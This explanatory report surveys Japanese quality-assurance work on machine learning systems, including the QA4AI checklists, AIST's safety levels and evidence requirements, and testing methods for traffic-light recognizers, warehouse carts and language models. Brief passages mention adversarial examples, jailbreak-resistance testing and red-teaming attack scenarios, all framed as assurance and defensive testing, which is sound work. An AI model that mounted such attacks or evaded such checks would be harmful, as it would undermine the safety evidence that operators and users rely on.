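# Japanese research programs on the assurance of machine learning systems

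## What Japanese programs mean by assuring a machine learning system

In engineering, assurance means giving justified confidence, backed by recorded evidence, that a system meets stated requirements. Since about 2018, Japanese research institutes, companies and universities have built assurance methods for products that contain machine learning, where some of the behavior is learned from data instead of programmed by hand. Engineers call the trained part of such a product the machine learning component; the rest is conventional software and hardware. The Japanese methods range from checklists to mathematical proofs about automated driving. Most come from the volunteer QA4AI Consortium, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA).

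### Why ordinary software assurance breaks down

Conventional software assurance starts from a specification. In *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて* (2022), 小西, 大岩 and 妹尾 (Konishi, Oiwa and Seo, all of AIST) describe how people refine what the software must do until every detail is explicit, then test the details and work back up to the whole. Machine learning is attractive exactly where nobody can write such a specification. Developers supply a large body of data instead, so parts of the resulting software have no specification to test against.

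AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) uses a traffic-light recognizer for a self-driving car as a running example. It receives a camera image and reports green, yellow or red. A programmer can write "stop on red" in one line, but nobody can define in pixel values what a red light looks like at dusk, in fog or half hidden by a van. So the developers collect labelled images and train a neural network on them, and the criterion for "red" is spread across a huge number of parameters that no engineer set individually.

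The developers can at least list the situations the recognizer will meet. AIST's sample list has three colors, two times of day and six kinds of weather, which makes 36 combinations, and AIST warns that the list is far from complete. Lights also differ in form, height and spacing from one prefecture to the next. AIST expects the number of combinations to reach 10,000 in real applications, too many to collect data for each one.

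Existing quality measures work poorly for such a component. Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed the measures in SQuaRE, the international standard series for software quality. One measure compares the number of missing functions with the number of specified functions. The recognizer has a single large, fuzzy function, "read the light", so this count is not meaningful. Another measure counts the independent paths through a program's code. A neural network has only one path, so an erratic network and a stable one get the same score. They propose dividing the data into pieces that experts in the application find meaningful, such as red lights at night in heavy rain, and evaluating each piece as a separate function.

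Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), all at the car-parts maker Denso, took this further in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*. They propose treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as part of the design specification. Developers usually collect one dataset and split it, so the test set has the same gaps as the training set. If nobody photographed a traffic light in snow, both sets lack such images, and the omission does not lower the test score. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that developers fix the make-up of the test data beforehand (in their example, 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights) and set a required accuracy for each condition. Their sample targets for telling pedestrians from vehicles are to classify correctly 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on fine days, and 85% of each on fine nights.

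Even a well-specified test set can become outdated. Suppose a city replaces some of its old signal lamps with flat LED panels. The recognizer's code and parameters don't change, but the images it receives now differ from those in the test set, which researchers call distributional shift or concept drift. Retraining on pictures of the new panels may help, but AIST notes that an update can also reduce quality, for instance on the old lamps that remain. Developers therefore have to plan for monitoring and repeated checks before the product ships.

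Stability is also a problem. Kuwajima and colleagues describe adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to lead a network to a confident wrong answer. A tester of conventional software can usually treat one function as one unit, but a network's correct answer on one photograph of a red light is weak evidence that it will be correct on a nearly identical photograph.

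### Three senses of "formal"

Computer scientists mostly use the word "formal" for mathematical proof. In Japanese work on machine learning, "formal assurance" can also mean a documented process with levels or statistical testing against stated criteria. The evidence differs a great deal among the three.

Assurance can mean following a documented process with levels. Developers judge how much harm a wrong answer could do, choose a level to match, and then do and record the work that level requires. The main example is AIST's guideline, which distinguishes external quality, which is what the component must deliver to the system around it, from internal quality, which developers can check while building it. For the recognizer, reading correctly in all weather is a matter of external quality, and having enough snowy images in the data set is a matter of internal quality. AIST assumes that no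 number can satisfactorily capture external quality in general, so developers argue for it indirectly, through the internal checks.

Such a record can show an outside reviewer that the team considered snow, collected images of it and tested on them, but not that the recognizer will read the next snowy light correctly. Concluding that a component is good because the work was careful is an engineering judgment, and AIST is fairly open about this. It considers it impractical to strictly guarantee that a machine learning component always operates safely, and expects surrounding conventional software to supply much of the protection. For example, a car might slow down whenever its map shows a signal that the recognizer has failed to report.

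**Statistical testing against stated criteria** means that developers set a pass mark and measure whether the system meets it. In *機械学習ソフトウェアの品質評価*, Nakajima (中島, 2019), who chairs AIST's guideline committee, calls testing the practical method of evaluating quality in general. For machine learning, he combines varied data sets with metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the answer. For example, if the tester slightly darkens a photograph of a red light, the answer should still be red, and checking this doesn't require a definition of red.

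The number of test images limits how low an error rate testing can support. Suppose the recognizer reads *n* independent snowy images without an error. If its true error rate in snow were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, roughly 3/*n*. Three hundred images read without error therefore support a claim of at most 1% errors, and three thousand support a claim of at most 0.1%.

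AIST accepts that a safety-critical data set may contain a higher share of snowy images than Tokyo's weather would produce, because snow falls there on only one or two days a year. At one day a year, a test set of 10,000 images that matched the weather would include about 27 snowy ones. A system could get all 27 right and still have an error rate of about one in ten in snow. AIST notes that overrepresenting rare conditions could do harm in a shop's sales forecast, where average performance matters most.

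The calculation holds only for images like those in the test set, so it must be redone if the lamps change. For rare and serious events, the amount of testing required also becomes impractical. JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) cites an estimate that demonstrating the safety of an automated vehicle at 95% confidence would take about 11 billion miles of driving, with similar long-distance testing needed again whenever the developer modifies the system.

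**Mathematical proof.** A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. Hasuo, a computer scientist at NII, illustrates this with model checking, in which an algorithm examines a simplified machine with a finite number of states, one of them bad. The algorithm computes all the states the machine can reach, which takes finite time, and confirms that the bad one is not among them. This covers every possible input sequence, which nobody could do by trying them all because there are infinitely many.

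For the car, the bad state could be "in the junction on red", and a proof could show that the control software never enters it. But the software gets the color of the light only from the recognizer. If the recognizer reports green when the light is red, the car drives through even though the proof is still valid. Certified robustness is a proof about the network itself. It shows that the network's answer cannot change while its input varies within a stated range, for instance when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. That would rule out adversarial examples within the range, but it doesn't show that the original answer was right, and it doesn't cover changes as large as those a snowstorm causes. Nobody can prove that the network reads every red light correctly, or even specify this requirement, because nobody has a mathematical definition of the images that show a red light.

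NII's researchers know this limit. JST's project description, *HASUO Metamathematics for Systems Design*, describes a plan to combine statistical methods with a "top-down" use of logic, which breaks a safety goal into smaller assumptions that are easier to assert, check and enforce. For the traffic light, "never enter on red" might break down into an assumption about the brakes and an assumption that the recognizer reports red at a certain distance from the stop line. A proof shows that the goal follows from the assumptions. Testing has to support the assumption about the recognizer, and a documented process records who tested it and on what.

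### Safety levels, guidance, standards and law

The idea of graded levels comes from functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control equipment working correctly. The basic international standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SIL), and a higher level requires a lower rate of dangerous failure. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 corresponds to an average rate between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 100,000 hours, and each further level is ten times stricter. Nobody can measure such low rates by running software for a while, so the standard also ties each level to development and checking techniques. At the strong request of industry, AIST matched the upper four of its seven AI safety levels to SIL. It added three lower levels for minor harms that conventional safety standards leave out.

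Most of the Japanese documents are voluntary guidance. AIST says that its guideline is non-binding and that the "normative" provisions are normative only for those who choose to adopt it. It says the same in its 2025 guideline for generative AI, *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン*. JAMA intends its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* mainly for its member automakers. Guidance can still become binding through a contract, and AIST expects customers to write its requirements into the specifications they give suppliers.

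A standard is a document that a recognized body such as ISO or IEC has agreed through its committees. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ISO publishes three grades of document: technical reports, technical specifications and full international standards (妹尾, 2024, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドラインとエコシステムの構築について*). Even a published standard may contain only advice. For example, ISO 34502 "provides guidance" on evaluating automated driving with traffic scenarios, according to its scope statement in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*.

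A binding rule applies whether or not a company agrees to it. Japanese exporters watch one such rule, the European Union's AI Act. Oiwa (大岩, 2025), who led AIST's guideline project, stresses in *先端AIの品質マネジメントについての今後の展望* that the Act covers foreign companies serving the European market and sets fines as a share of worldwide sales. European standards bodies are writing the technical rules that accompany the Act, so standards gain legal weight in Europe. Japan has had an AI Promotion Act since June 2025.

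### Who pays and who writes

Public money pays for the work at AIST and NII. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a government agency for industrial research, commissioned AIST's quality project from fiscal 2018 to 2023. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) then began funding it directly, and NEDO has since commissioned a new AI safety project from AIST. The interest is partly commercial. 小西 and colleagues argue that without an agreed method, a supplier cannot reassure customers, defend its work after an accident or get credit for better quality. They also think Japan will struggle to match the United States and China in developing AI but could lead in quality management, a traditional Japanese strength.

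The proof work had a different funder, the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). According to Hasuo (2019), JST's ERATO program selects two to four basic research projects a year from all fields of science, and his own project had about 50 people.

Company engineers do much of the writing. AIST's committee has included engineers from Toyota, Honda, Denso, Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC and IBM Japan, alongside academics. AIST states in its generative AI guideline that members contribute as individual engineers and do not speak for their employers. Their involvement keeps the requirements close to what developers can do, but it also means that people from firms that may later undergo assessment help set those requirements.

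QA4AI is even more loosely organized. Ogawa of Hitachi, a vice-chair of the consortium who also sits on AIST's committee, counted 78 individuals and three organizations, all volunteers, with no legal entity behind them (小川 2023, *ポジショントーク*). He calls QA4AI's guideline "grassroots" and AIST's a "big tree", but says this is only his own reading.

JAMA writes for the automakers and draws on public research. The Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI, 2024) has a central role in METI's SAKURA project, where it develops a database of driving scenarios and shares its findings with JAMA. The newest body, the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), brings together 13 ministries and agencies and four national research bodies. It studies evaluation criteria and methods and works with its foreign counterparts. 大岩 does not list enforcement among its tasks. AISI's publications build partly on AIST's, and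 its *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) has an appendix on the fourth edition of the AIST guideline.

| Body | Role | Main dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| JST | Pays | ERATO project at NII, October 2016 to March 2025 | JST |
| QA4AI Consortium | Writes | Founded April 2018; first guideline May 2019 | 小川 |
| NEDO | Pays | AIST's quality project, fiscal 2018 to 2023 | 妹尾 |
| AIST | Writes | Committee 2018; first guideline June 2020; generative AI guideline May 2025 | 妹尾, 大岩 |
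| JAMA | Writes | First framework October 2020; version 4.0 December 2025 | JAMA |
| METI | Pays and writes | AI governance guidelines July 2021; direct funding of AIST's project from fiscal 2024 | 大岩, 妹尾 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Writes | Founded February 14, 2024 | 大岩 |

These dates look slow compared with the pace of the technology. *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* (大岩, 2026) compared in May 2026 how long safety standards took to follow three kinds of software. Conventional software and its engineering methods developed together for about 30 years before the IEC safety standard for software arrived in 2000. Deep learning took off in 2012, and its first ISO technical report on functional safety came around 2024. Generative AI took off around 2022 and its risks surfaced within a year or two, but the comparison has question marks in place of a date for its standard.

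## The QA4AI Consortium's guidelines for AI products

The QA4AI Consortium published its first guideline in May 2019, about a year before AIST's. According to *QA for the Better* (徳, 2025), many kinds of organizations were already building and using products that used machine learning when the consortium formed in 2018. Industry had no clear answer on how to manage the risks of these products or assure their quality. 徳 (Toku) works at Mitsubishi Electric and helps run the consortium.

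Many of the people who took up the problem were testers and quality engineers. Eleven members wrote the consortium's 2020 conference paper, *Guidelines for Quality Assurance of Machine Learning-based Artificial Intelligence*. They included Ishikawa, Masuda, Toku, who also advises a software testing symposium, and Ogawa of Hitachi, whose fields include testing and model checking. Testers compare what a product does with what it should do, but for machine learning systems they often lack a definition of what the system should do. In a 2018 poster at NII, Ishikawa and Yoshioka noted that engineers learn how such a system behaves only by trying it. They were already building a community in which companies could share their problems and practices. The need seems to have been widespread. Kuwajima and Ishikawa cite a survey in which more than 40% of participants said that existing approaches did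 not work for assuring machine learning systems.

The guideline has a common part that applies to every product, and working groups write chapters on particular kinds of product. The early chapters covered content generation, well before the boom in generative AI, as well as voice interfaces, industrial processes and automated driving. Later editions added document reading and a part on explaining a model's outputs, and in 2024 the consortium began work on large language models. 徳 says that the consortium updates the guideline at least once a year. Companies and agencies have cited the editions of August 2020, July 2022 and April 2025, the last of which is on GitHub.

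### Five axes and their checklists

The common part of the guidelines divides quality into five axes, each with a checklist. *SQuaRE 品質モデルの AI へのマッピング* (込山 and 向山, 2022) lists the 46 headings of the July 2022 edition.

Under data integrity, the developers check whether they have enough training data, whether they may legally use it and whether their test data are valid. Scratched parts are rare on a good production line, so it may be hard to collect enough pictures of them. The test pictures also have to be independent of the training pictures, so the developers cannot photograph one scratched part ten times and divide the pictures between the two sets.

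Model robustness covers accuracy, the diversity of the test data and the checking of updated models. Another item concerns models that become less accurate as conditions change, as a scratch detector might when a supplier changes the finish on the metal.

System quality concerns the whole product. Its items include how well the system avoids accidents, limits the damage when one happens and contains the influence of the AI. A second inspection later in the process would help with the last two, although it would not improve the model's accuracy.

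Process agility is mostly about how fast the team can collect data, analyze a problem, recover from it and release a fix. It also covers automation and version tracking. If the camera starts rejecting good parts, the factory will need to restore the previous model within the hour. 徳 says that automation is necessary because building and running models takes large amounts of data. He also lists CACE, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", as a separate trait of AI products. In ordinary software, a programmer can often fix one rule and retest the parts that depend on it. But retraining a model on 50 new pictures of one kind of scratch may change its answers on every other kind, so the team has to repeat all the tests.

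Customer expectation has only five headings, including how much stakeholders expect, how well they understand the technology and how closely they need the product to conform to standards. 徳 adds how much explanation they will want after a failure and how much they will cooperate once the product is in use.

This last axis looks out of place, since lowering a buyer's expectations does not improve the product. 込山 and 向山, both of NEC, explain that the SQuaRE standards treat stakeholders' needs as an input for writing requirements and the development process as an influence on product quality, rather than as qualities in their own right. They suggest that QA4AI needed an axis for each because developers who program by example find it hard to predict what quality they can deliver, and so hard to agree on it in advance. The buyer therefore has to accept the nature of machine learning at the start,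 and the developers have to keep improving the product afterwards.

A detector that catches 98% of scratched parts misses 200 of every 10,000 scratched parts, and whether it is a good product depends on whether the factory planned for those misses or expected none. A plant-safety guideline published on the website of Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency reports that one AI vendor found it hard to get customers to understand how reliable its AI was. 徳 says the consortium wants to give developers and customers reasonable reassurance and to prevent excessive expectations.

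The consortium recommends balancing the five axes so that none lags far behind. According to 徳, a team sets quality targets and raises all five axes step by step, from the quality of a beta version to that of a finished product. *QA4AIに則ったMLOpsツールの活用* (宇佐見, 2022) shows one way to do this. 宇佐見 (Usami), who develops visual inspection products at Hacarus, scores a product on the checklists, plots the five results on a radar chart and sets a standard for each of the alpha, beta and official releases.

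A chart like this makes a weak axis easy to see, but it gives no way to weigh a gain on one axis against a loss on another. A team that releases a new model every day has less time to verify each one, so it gains process agility and may lose model robustness. *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2020), from the German institute Fraunhofer IESE, Fujitsu and Nanzan University, reviewed QA4AI's guideline along with similar quality models. It concluded that researchers had not studied the relations between such attributes enough to know whether a product can satisfy them all together.

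### The chapter on voice interfaces

The domain chapters are more concrete. The chapter on voice interfaces covers smart speakers, car navigation and household appliances. *Introduction of QA4AI guideline(VUI)* (Matsu, 2022) summarizes it.

The chapter first describes the difficulties of each learned component. In speech recognition, the same words produce different input depending on the speaker's sex, the room and the distance to the microphone. The product also has to keep up with newly popular words, which makes process agility important. Because speaking is easy, people can trigger functions unintentionally, and a misheard command can operate another device in the house. In a car, the system must also choose when to speak and how much to say so that it doesn't distract the driver.

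The test plan that follows sets out which tests suit which part at each level, from single units through integration to the whole system, for both the conventional software and the learned parts. A section on privacy covers voice recordings. A lawyer advised the working group on this section and reviewed the text.

The most usable piece is probably a five-step scale for rating responses:

1. The system runs the wrong function. The user says "play some music" and gets a horoscope.
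2. It picks the right function but does the wrong thing with it. "Stop the music" skips to the next track, or "recline the seat" brings the seat upright.
3. It does the right thing with the wrong content, such as songs by another singer or a route to another destination.
4. The response is acceptable but not quite right. "Play songs that suit the summer" produces songs, though hardly summer classics.
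5. The response is what the user meant.

With this scale, a team can rate several hundred recorded commands and compare the results for speakers at different distances, such as one meter and four meters. The raters must be able to tell what the user wanted, but they do not need a full specification of correct behavior. Matsu says that the product determines how far down the scale a response may fall, but that steps 1 to 3 concern quality that customers take for granted.

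The steps rank misunderstandings, though, not the harm they could cause. Step 2 includes both a skipped song and a car seat that moves the wrong way, but only the car seat could hurt someone. A horoscope at step 1 is harmless. Counting low ratings alone would miss these differences in harm, so the ratings can't replace the chapter's separate treatment of functional safety.

### Testing conversational language models

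The consortium has drawn up twelve evaluation items for conversational systems built on large language models. 徳 lists them with suggested methods, many of which are public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions).

| Item | What the tester checks | Benchmarks or methods named |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Summarizing, translating, classifying, answering questions and so on | GLUE, SuperGLUE |
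| Tool use | Correct inputs to outside tools, successful runs, completed tasks | Dedicated measures such as CodeBLEU |
| Creativity and diversity | Variety among repeated answers | No settled method |
| Controllability | Obedience to instructions on format and forbidden content | Metamorphic testing |
| General factual accuracy | Answers from the model's own knowledge, with no information in the prompt | TriviaQA, KoLA |
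| Accuracy on supplied knowledge | Answers from facts given in the prompt or in extra training | None |
| Grounds for answers | Validity of the evidence given with an answer | None |
| Fairness | Bias about sex, race and other sensitive attributes | StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, BOLD |
| Safety | Toxic or harmful answers | OLID, RealToxicityPrompts, HarmfulQ |
| Data governance | Copyright, privacy and limits on the use of data | None |
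| Robustness | Stable answers when the input changes slightly | AdvGLUE, ANLI |
| Security | Resistance to jailbreaks and other attack prompts | Experiments with specific attacks |

Benchmarks are convenient, but some of these are outdated. GLUE and SuperGLUE date from 2018 and 2019, and models have long exceeded the human scores on both, so they hardly distinguish between current models. They are also in English. A company with a Japanese help desk would learn more from testing models on a few hundred of its own customers' questions.

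Metamorphic testing works for language models much as it does for the darkened photograph of a red light. The tester changes an input *x* into *T*(*x*) and states in advance how the two outputs should relate. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still test a program that computes sines by checking that sin(*x*) and sin(π − *x*) are equal. If they differ, at least one is wrong.

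A company's internal assistant might have two instructions: answer in exactly three bullet points, and never mention an individual's salary. A tester asks how to apply for parental leave, then asks again more politely or with an added sentence about the weather. The wording of the answers may differ, but both should have three bullet points and no salaries. In a second kind of test, the tester changes the instruction from three bullet points to five, and the answer should then have five. With 200 questions and four variations of each, the tester gets 800 comparisons that a short script can check, without having to write any reference answers.

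The tests with reworded questions check whether answers are consistent, not whether they are true. An assistant that gave the same three useless bullet points to every question would pass all of them, though it would fail the test that changes the number of points requested from three to five. The tests also cover only the kinds of question that the tester starts from.

Language models also usually vary their answers even when the question stays the same. Suppose the assistant follows the format 95% of the time, whatever the wording. Both answers in a pair will then follow it only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so about one pair in ten will contain a failure unrelated to the rewording. The tester can establish a baseline by first repeating the original question several times.

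Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, which connects the model to a search of their own documents. To evaluate these systems, 徳 points to RAGAS, a set of measures that separates failures of the search from failures of the model. Among these measures, context recall is the share of the needed information that the search found, and faithfulness is how far the answer follows from what the search found. If the search returns an old leave policy and the assistant reports it correctly, the employee gets the wrong answer despite perfect faithfulness, and the developers know to repair the search.

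### What a completed checklist is worth

QA4AI's guideline is a lighter form of documented-process assurance. Developers assess their own products, the guideline sets no pass marks, and the consortium does not certify anyone. A high score means that a team considered the questions and was satisfied with its own answers. It does not give an error rate, and two teams could reasonably score the same product differently.

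徳 describes the guideline as a collection of best practices, covering what problems arise and how to think about them, and says that these differ with how people build and use a product. A single threshold for a smart speaker and a self-driving car would therefore make little sense. He also doesn't want quality assurance to get in developers' way. The consortium has no legal entity, and its members are volunteers who take part by invitation and on a best-effort basis, so it seems unlikely that it could inspect products and take responsibility for certifying them.

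The drawback of the guidelines is that they are vague. Siebert and colleagues judged that existing quality models, including the metrics they propose, were often too abstract to be useful to practitioners and needed tailoring. They started instead from a single case, a system that sorts purchase requests at Fujitsu's accounting center. They interviewed the people involved, selected the attributes that mattered and attached a metric or a concrete check to each. This approach takes more work for every product, and someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

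Companies use the guideline, though the evidence is mostly their own presentations. At Hacarus, 宇佐見 uses the checklist to choose software tools. He starts from an item, such as speed of recovery, and asks which tool would help, rather than adopting a tool and then looking for a use. For speed of recovery he suggests MLflow, which stores past models and the records of their experiments, so that the team can decide which version to restore. He explains the method in his slides but doesn't give any product's scores or show whether higher scores went with fewer failures.

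The connection is looser in SmartHR's *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び* (2025), where the company's three-person quality unit lists the April 2025 edition as a reference, along with AIST's guideline and the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide to red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses. The unit tried out attack scenarios from the red-teaming guide on one of SmartHR's products. The QA4AI guidelines leave the choice of quality criteria open, and the unit concluded that each product team has to agree on its own, including the acceptable level of quality and any score thresholds, and keep revising them after release.

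Citadel AI (2024), which sells tools for testing and monitoring AI, presents QA4AI's guideline as the benchmark-based way to evaluate a dialogue system before release. In April 2026, the company's 杉山 (Sugiyama) was more reserved in material for AIQMI, an AI quality initiative at AIST. He wrote that many documents, including QA4AI's, list criteria for generative AI, but that some criteria, such as ethics, are extremely hard to quantify.

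Other Japanese bodies treat the guideline as an established reference. The plant-safety guideline cites the August 2020 edition, and the fourth edition of AIST's guideline has a section on how it relates to QA4AI's. The Japan Deep Learning Association used the QA4AI guideline as a starting point for a handbook on development contracts. JDLA (2021) argues that QA4AI and AIST both deal with quality as the end user experiences it. A start-up and its client have a different problem, because they must agree on what the start-up promises to deliver before the model is trained.

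## How the AIST guideline turns hazards into required evidence

The AIST guideline ties the amount of checking to the harm that a wrong answer could cause, whereas QA4AI leaves each team to decide how much is enough. Developers set a safety level based on the possible accident, and that level determines the list of work they must do and record. The third edition, from January 2023, is the latest in English. A fourth came out in Japanese in December 2023, and AIST still lists its English version as forthcoming.

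### From the product to the learned component

AIST divides quality into three layers. The top layer, quality in use, belongs to the whole product as its users experience it, while the two below it, external and internal quality, belong to the learned component. AIST illustrates the layers with a car's object recognizer and a share-trading service. A simpler example is a cart that drives itself around a warehouse and uses a camera to look for people.

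The AIST guideline distinguishes quality in use, external quality and internal quality. For a warehouse cart with a camera, for example, the quality in use is that the cart doesn't run into anyone. The external quality needed for this is that the camera component reports a person in the aisle under any lighting the warehouse has. One internal quality that supports it is having enough pictures of people crouching in dim light in the data. Developers set requirements from the top down, starting with quality in use, then argue from the bottom up that they have met them. AIST doesn't prescribe any quality in use, because it depends too much on the application.

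The list of external qualities grew over the first three editions. According to 大岩, the first edition in 2020 had only safety (which AIST also calls risk avoidance) and performance. The second added fairness and some material on security, and the third added privacy and a full treatment of security. AIST kept these five qualities in the fourth edition. Safety has seven levels, and performance, fairness and privacy have three each. A performance target gets the top level if the product cannot do without it or a contract states it, and the middle level if the developers only promise their best effort. Level 0 is for projects that are still working out what to measure. Security has no levels. An attacker could undermine any of the other four qualities, so developers assess the risk of attack according to how much those qualities matter.

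These goals can conflict. Training on many dangerous situations may make a component safer but less accurate in ordinary ones, and improving fairness or privacy can also reduce accuracy. AIST settles one conflict between safety and fairness by definition. If a protective device works less well for women than for men, AIST treats this as a safety problem rather than a fairness problem, because a developer could otherwise make the device "fair" by making it worse for men.

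### Setting the safety level

To find the AI safety level (AISL), developers combine the severity of the worst expected harm with the chance that a person could prevent it. This is AIST's table for harm to people, slightly condensed:

| Worst expected harm | Unavoidable | Avoidable through human oversight | Human check or manual operation always needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Use IEC 61508 | Use IEC 61508 | Use IEC 61508 |
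| Permanent disability | Use IEC 61508 | AISL 2 | AISL 1 |
| Serious injury | Use IEC 61508 | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 |
| Minor injury | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| Minor injury that the victim can easily avoid | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| None | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

"Use IEC 61508" means the engineers first carry out a conventional functional safety analysis under that standard or a similar one for their industry. If the analysis assigns SIL 2 to the learned component, for example, the component gets AISL 2.

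The warehouse cart is heavy enough to break a worker's leg, but not to disable anyone permanently. An attendant walks behind it with a stop button. A broken leg is a serious injury that human oversight can avoid, so the guideline assigns the cart AISL 1. Without the attendant, the company would have to use IEC 61508. If the attendant had to approve every movement, the level would drop to AISL 0.2.

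Companies often test a machine with staff present and later let it run alone. AIST asks them to raise the component's quality target when they make that change. It is harder to judge how much an attendant reduces the risk. The middle column is based on the assumption that the attendant will notice the danger in time, but people who watch a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching closely.

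A second table covers financial harm. It assigns AISL 4 to a component that could threaten a company's survival if nobody could prevent the loss, and AISL 2 if a person checks every decision. The lower rows are surprisingly strict, since an unavoidable "minor loss of profit" gets AISL 1, the same level as a cart that can break a leg. AIST probably doesn't intend this for ordinary sales forecasts, which it discusses under performance, but a company that reads the table literally could do far more work than the risk justifies.

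Conventional software can lower the level required of the learned component. Suppose the cart also has a laser scanner, and an ordinary program stops the cart whenever the scanner finds an object within two meters, whatever the camera component reports. If the developers can show by established methods that this program is good enough, the learned component needs to meet only the next level down, which for the cart is AISL 0.2 instead of AISL 1. AIST keeps the seven levels and this one-step reduction in the fourth edition. In both editions, if the developers have done a conventional functional safety analysis, it takes priority, so they can't use the reduction to override it.

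The reduction makes sense because engineers know how to test a distance threshold but can't specify what a person looks like. However, AIST gives no figure for it. Each step on the SIL scale is a factor of ten, so to justify a one-step reduction, a monitor would have to catch about nine in ten of the component's dangerous errors. Whether it does depends on how often the monitor and the component fail in the same situations. For example, a scanner mounted at ankle height would miss a worker leaning into the aisle from a ladder. If the camera component also has trouble with unusual postures, the scanner adds little protection in such cases.

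### The evidence for each internal quality

The third edition has nine internal qualities in five groups: the design of the data (A), the data themselves (B), the trained model (C), the surrounding software (D) and operation (E). Each quality has graded requirements. AISL 0.1 requires Level 1 evidence, AISL 0.2 requires Level 2 and AISL 1 requires Level 3. The table below gives the main differences between Levels 2 and 3.

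| Internal quality | Main work at Level 2 | Main additions at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A-1: problem domain analysis | Document the risks and the conditions that affect them | Study earlier cases and trace causes with fault tree analysis |
| A-2: data design | Cover every pair of values for the most important risk factors | Choose and justify a coverage standard, such as pairs or triples |
| B-1: coverage of datasets | Compare the data for each case with the expected distribution | Measure coverage within each case |
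| B-2: uniformity of datasets | Estimate in advance how much data each risky case needs | None |
| B-3: adequacy of data | Control how workers label data and how the company buys it | Analyze the risks of bad labels and tampering |
| C-1: correctness of the model | Fix the pass mark before validation and test on additional data | Test the whole system, especially in risky cases |
| C-2: stability of the model | Test on slightly altered data | Give a formal guarantee for data outside the datasets |
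| D-1: reliability of software | Test the software under simulated operating conditions | Check the software to SIL 1, and test or formally verify the model in its real environment |
| E-1: maintaining quality in operation | Monitor results and repeat the old tests before an update | Make monitoring compatible with privacy and block bad automatic updates |

For eight of the nine qualities, the laser scanner moves the cart's requirements from the right-hand column back to the middle one. The exception is B-2, which has its own scale. AISL 0.2 and AISL 1 share the same requirement on that scale, so the scanner doesn't reduce the developers' work there.

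Many of the requirements concern the order of the work. C-1 requires developers to choose their accuracy threshold before they validate the model, so that they can't adopt whatever figure it reaches. B-3 requires a labeling policy before labeling starts. In the warehouse, somebody has to decide whether an arm reaching out from behind a shelf counts as a person. If two workers answer differently, the network is trained and tested on contradictory examples. The developers also need a rule for deciding whether an odd picture is a camera fault to delete or a rare situation to keep.

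D-1 is more important than it looks. AIST points out that the network may adapt to a bug in the training program, so that training appears to succeed and the bug stays hidden. The cart's computer may also run a compressed version of the model with less precise arithmetic, so test results from the developers' machines might not hold on the cart.

Under E-1, the company must repeat its old tests before an update, because a new version that detects 98% of people instead of 97% may still start to miss those in yellow vests. The company can repeat the tests only if it still has the old data, which privacy rules may have forced it to delete. AIST warns that in that case "the overall logic of system quality assurance may collapse."

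Some of the suggested checks are weak by AIST's own account. At Level 2, C-1 recommends examining the network's internals where possible, for example by measuring neuron coverage, which is how much of the network the test inputs activate. A later chapter cites experiments that found high accuracy with low coverage and poor accuracy with high coverage. Coverage also correlates only weakly with robustness against adversarial examples. A high neuron coverage score in a cart's quality record would therefore be poor evidence of safety.

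The fourth edition keeps all nine codes and adds five, for a total of 14 internal qualities. A-0 is a preliminary analysis of the problem and E-0 is continuous monitoring and recording. The other three, B-4, C-3 and D-2, mostly collect the requirements specific to fairness, privacy and security. A team concerned only with the cart's safety will find the structure largely familiar.

QA4AI's five axes overlap with this list but do not match it one to one. Data integrity corresponds roughly to groups A and B, and model robustness to group C. System quality covers both D-1 and AIST's upper layers. Process agility is closest to E-1, but E-1 concerns whether quality survives an update, while process agility also includes how fast the team can deliver one. No internal quality corresponds to customer expectation, which AIST deals with earlier, when the customer and the developer agree on the external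 levels. The bigger difference is that a QA4AI team can decide that two thirds of a checklist is enough, while an AIST team that has accepted AISL 1 can't drop C-2 just because it did well on B-1.

### Covering combinations and rare events

For A-1, the cart's developers list the conditions that could affect the camera component. AIST calls each kind of condition, such as lighting, an attribute, and each possibility, such as dim, a value. It expects real projects to have ten or more attributes. Ten attributes with four values each make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which is too many to photograph a person in each one.

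The usual alternative to testing every combination is pairwise coverage, which AIST takes from conventional software testing. Developers make sure that every value of one attribute appears with every value of every other attribute in at least one picture. Ten attributes with four values each form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of attributes, and each of these has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 45 × 16 = 720 pairs of values. One picture shows ten values at once, so it covers 45 of the 720. At least 16 pictures are therefore needed, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

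One picture per pair would be weak evidence, and B-1 requires enough data in each case. If the developers spread 4,800 test pictures evenly over the values, each pair would appear about 300 times. If the component made no errors on these pictures, the developers could claim an error rate of at most about 1% for each pair. Making the same claim for every full combination would require more than 300 million pictures.

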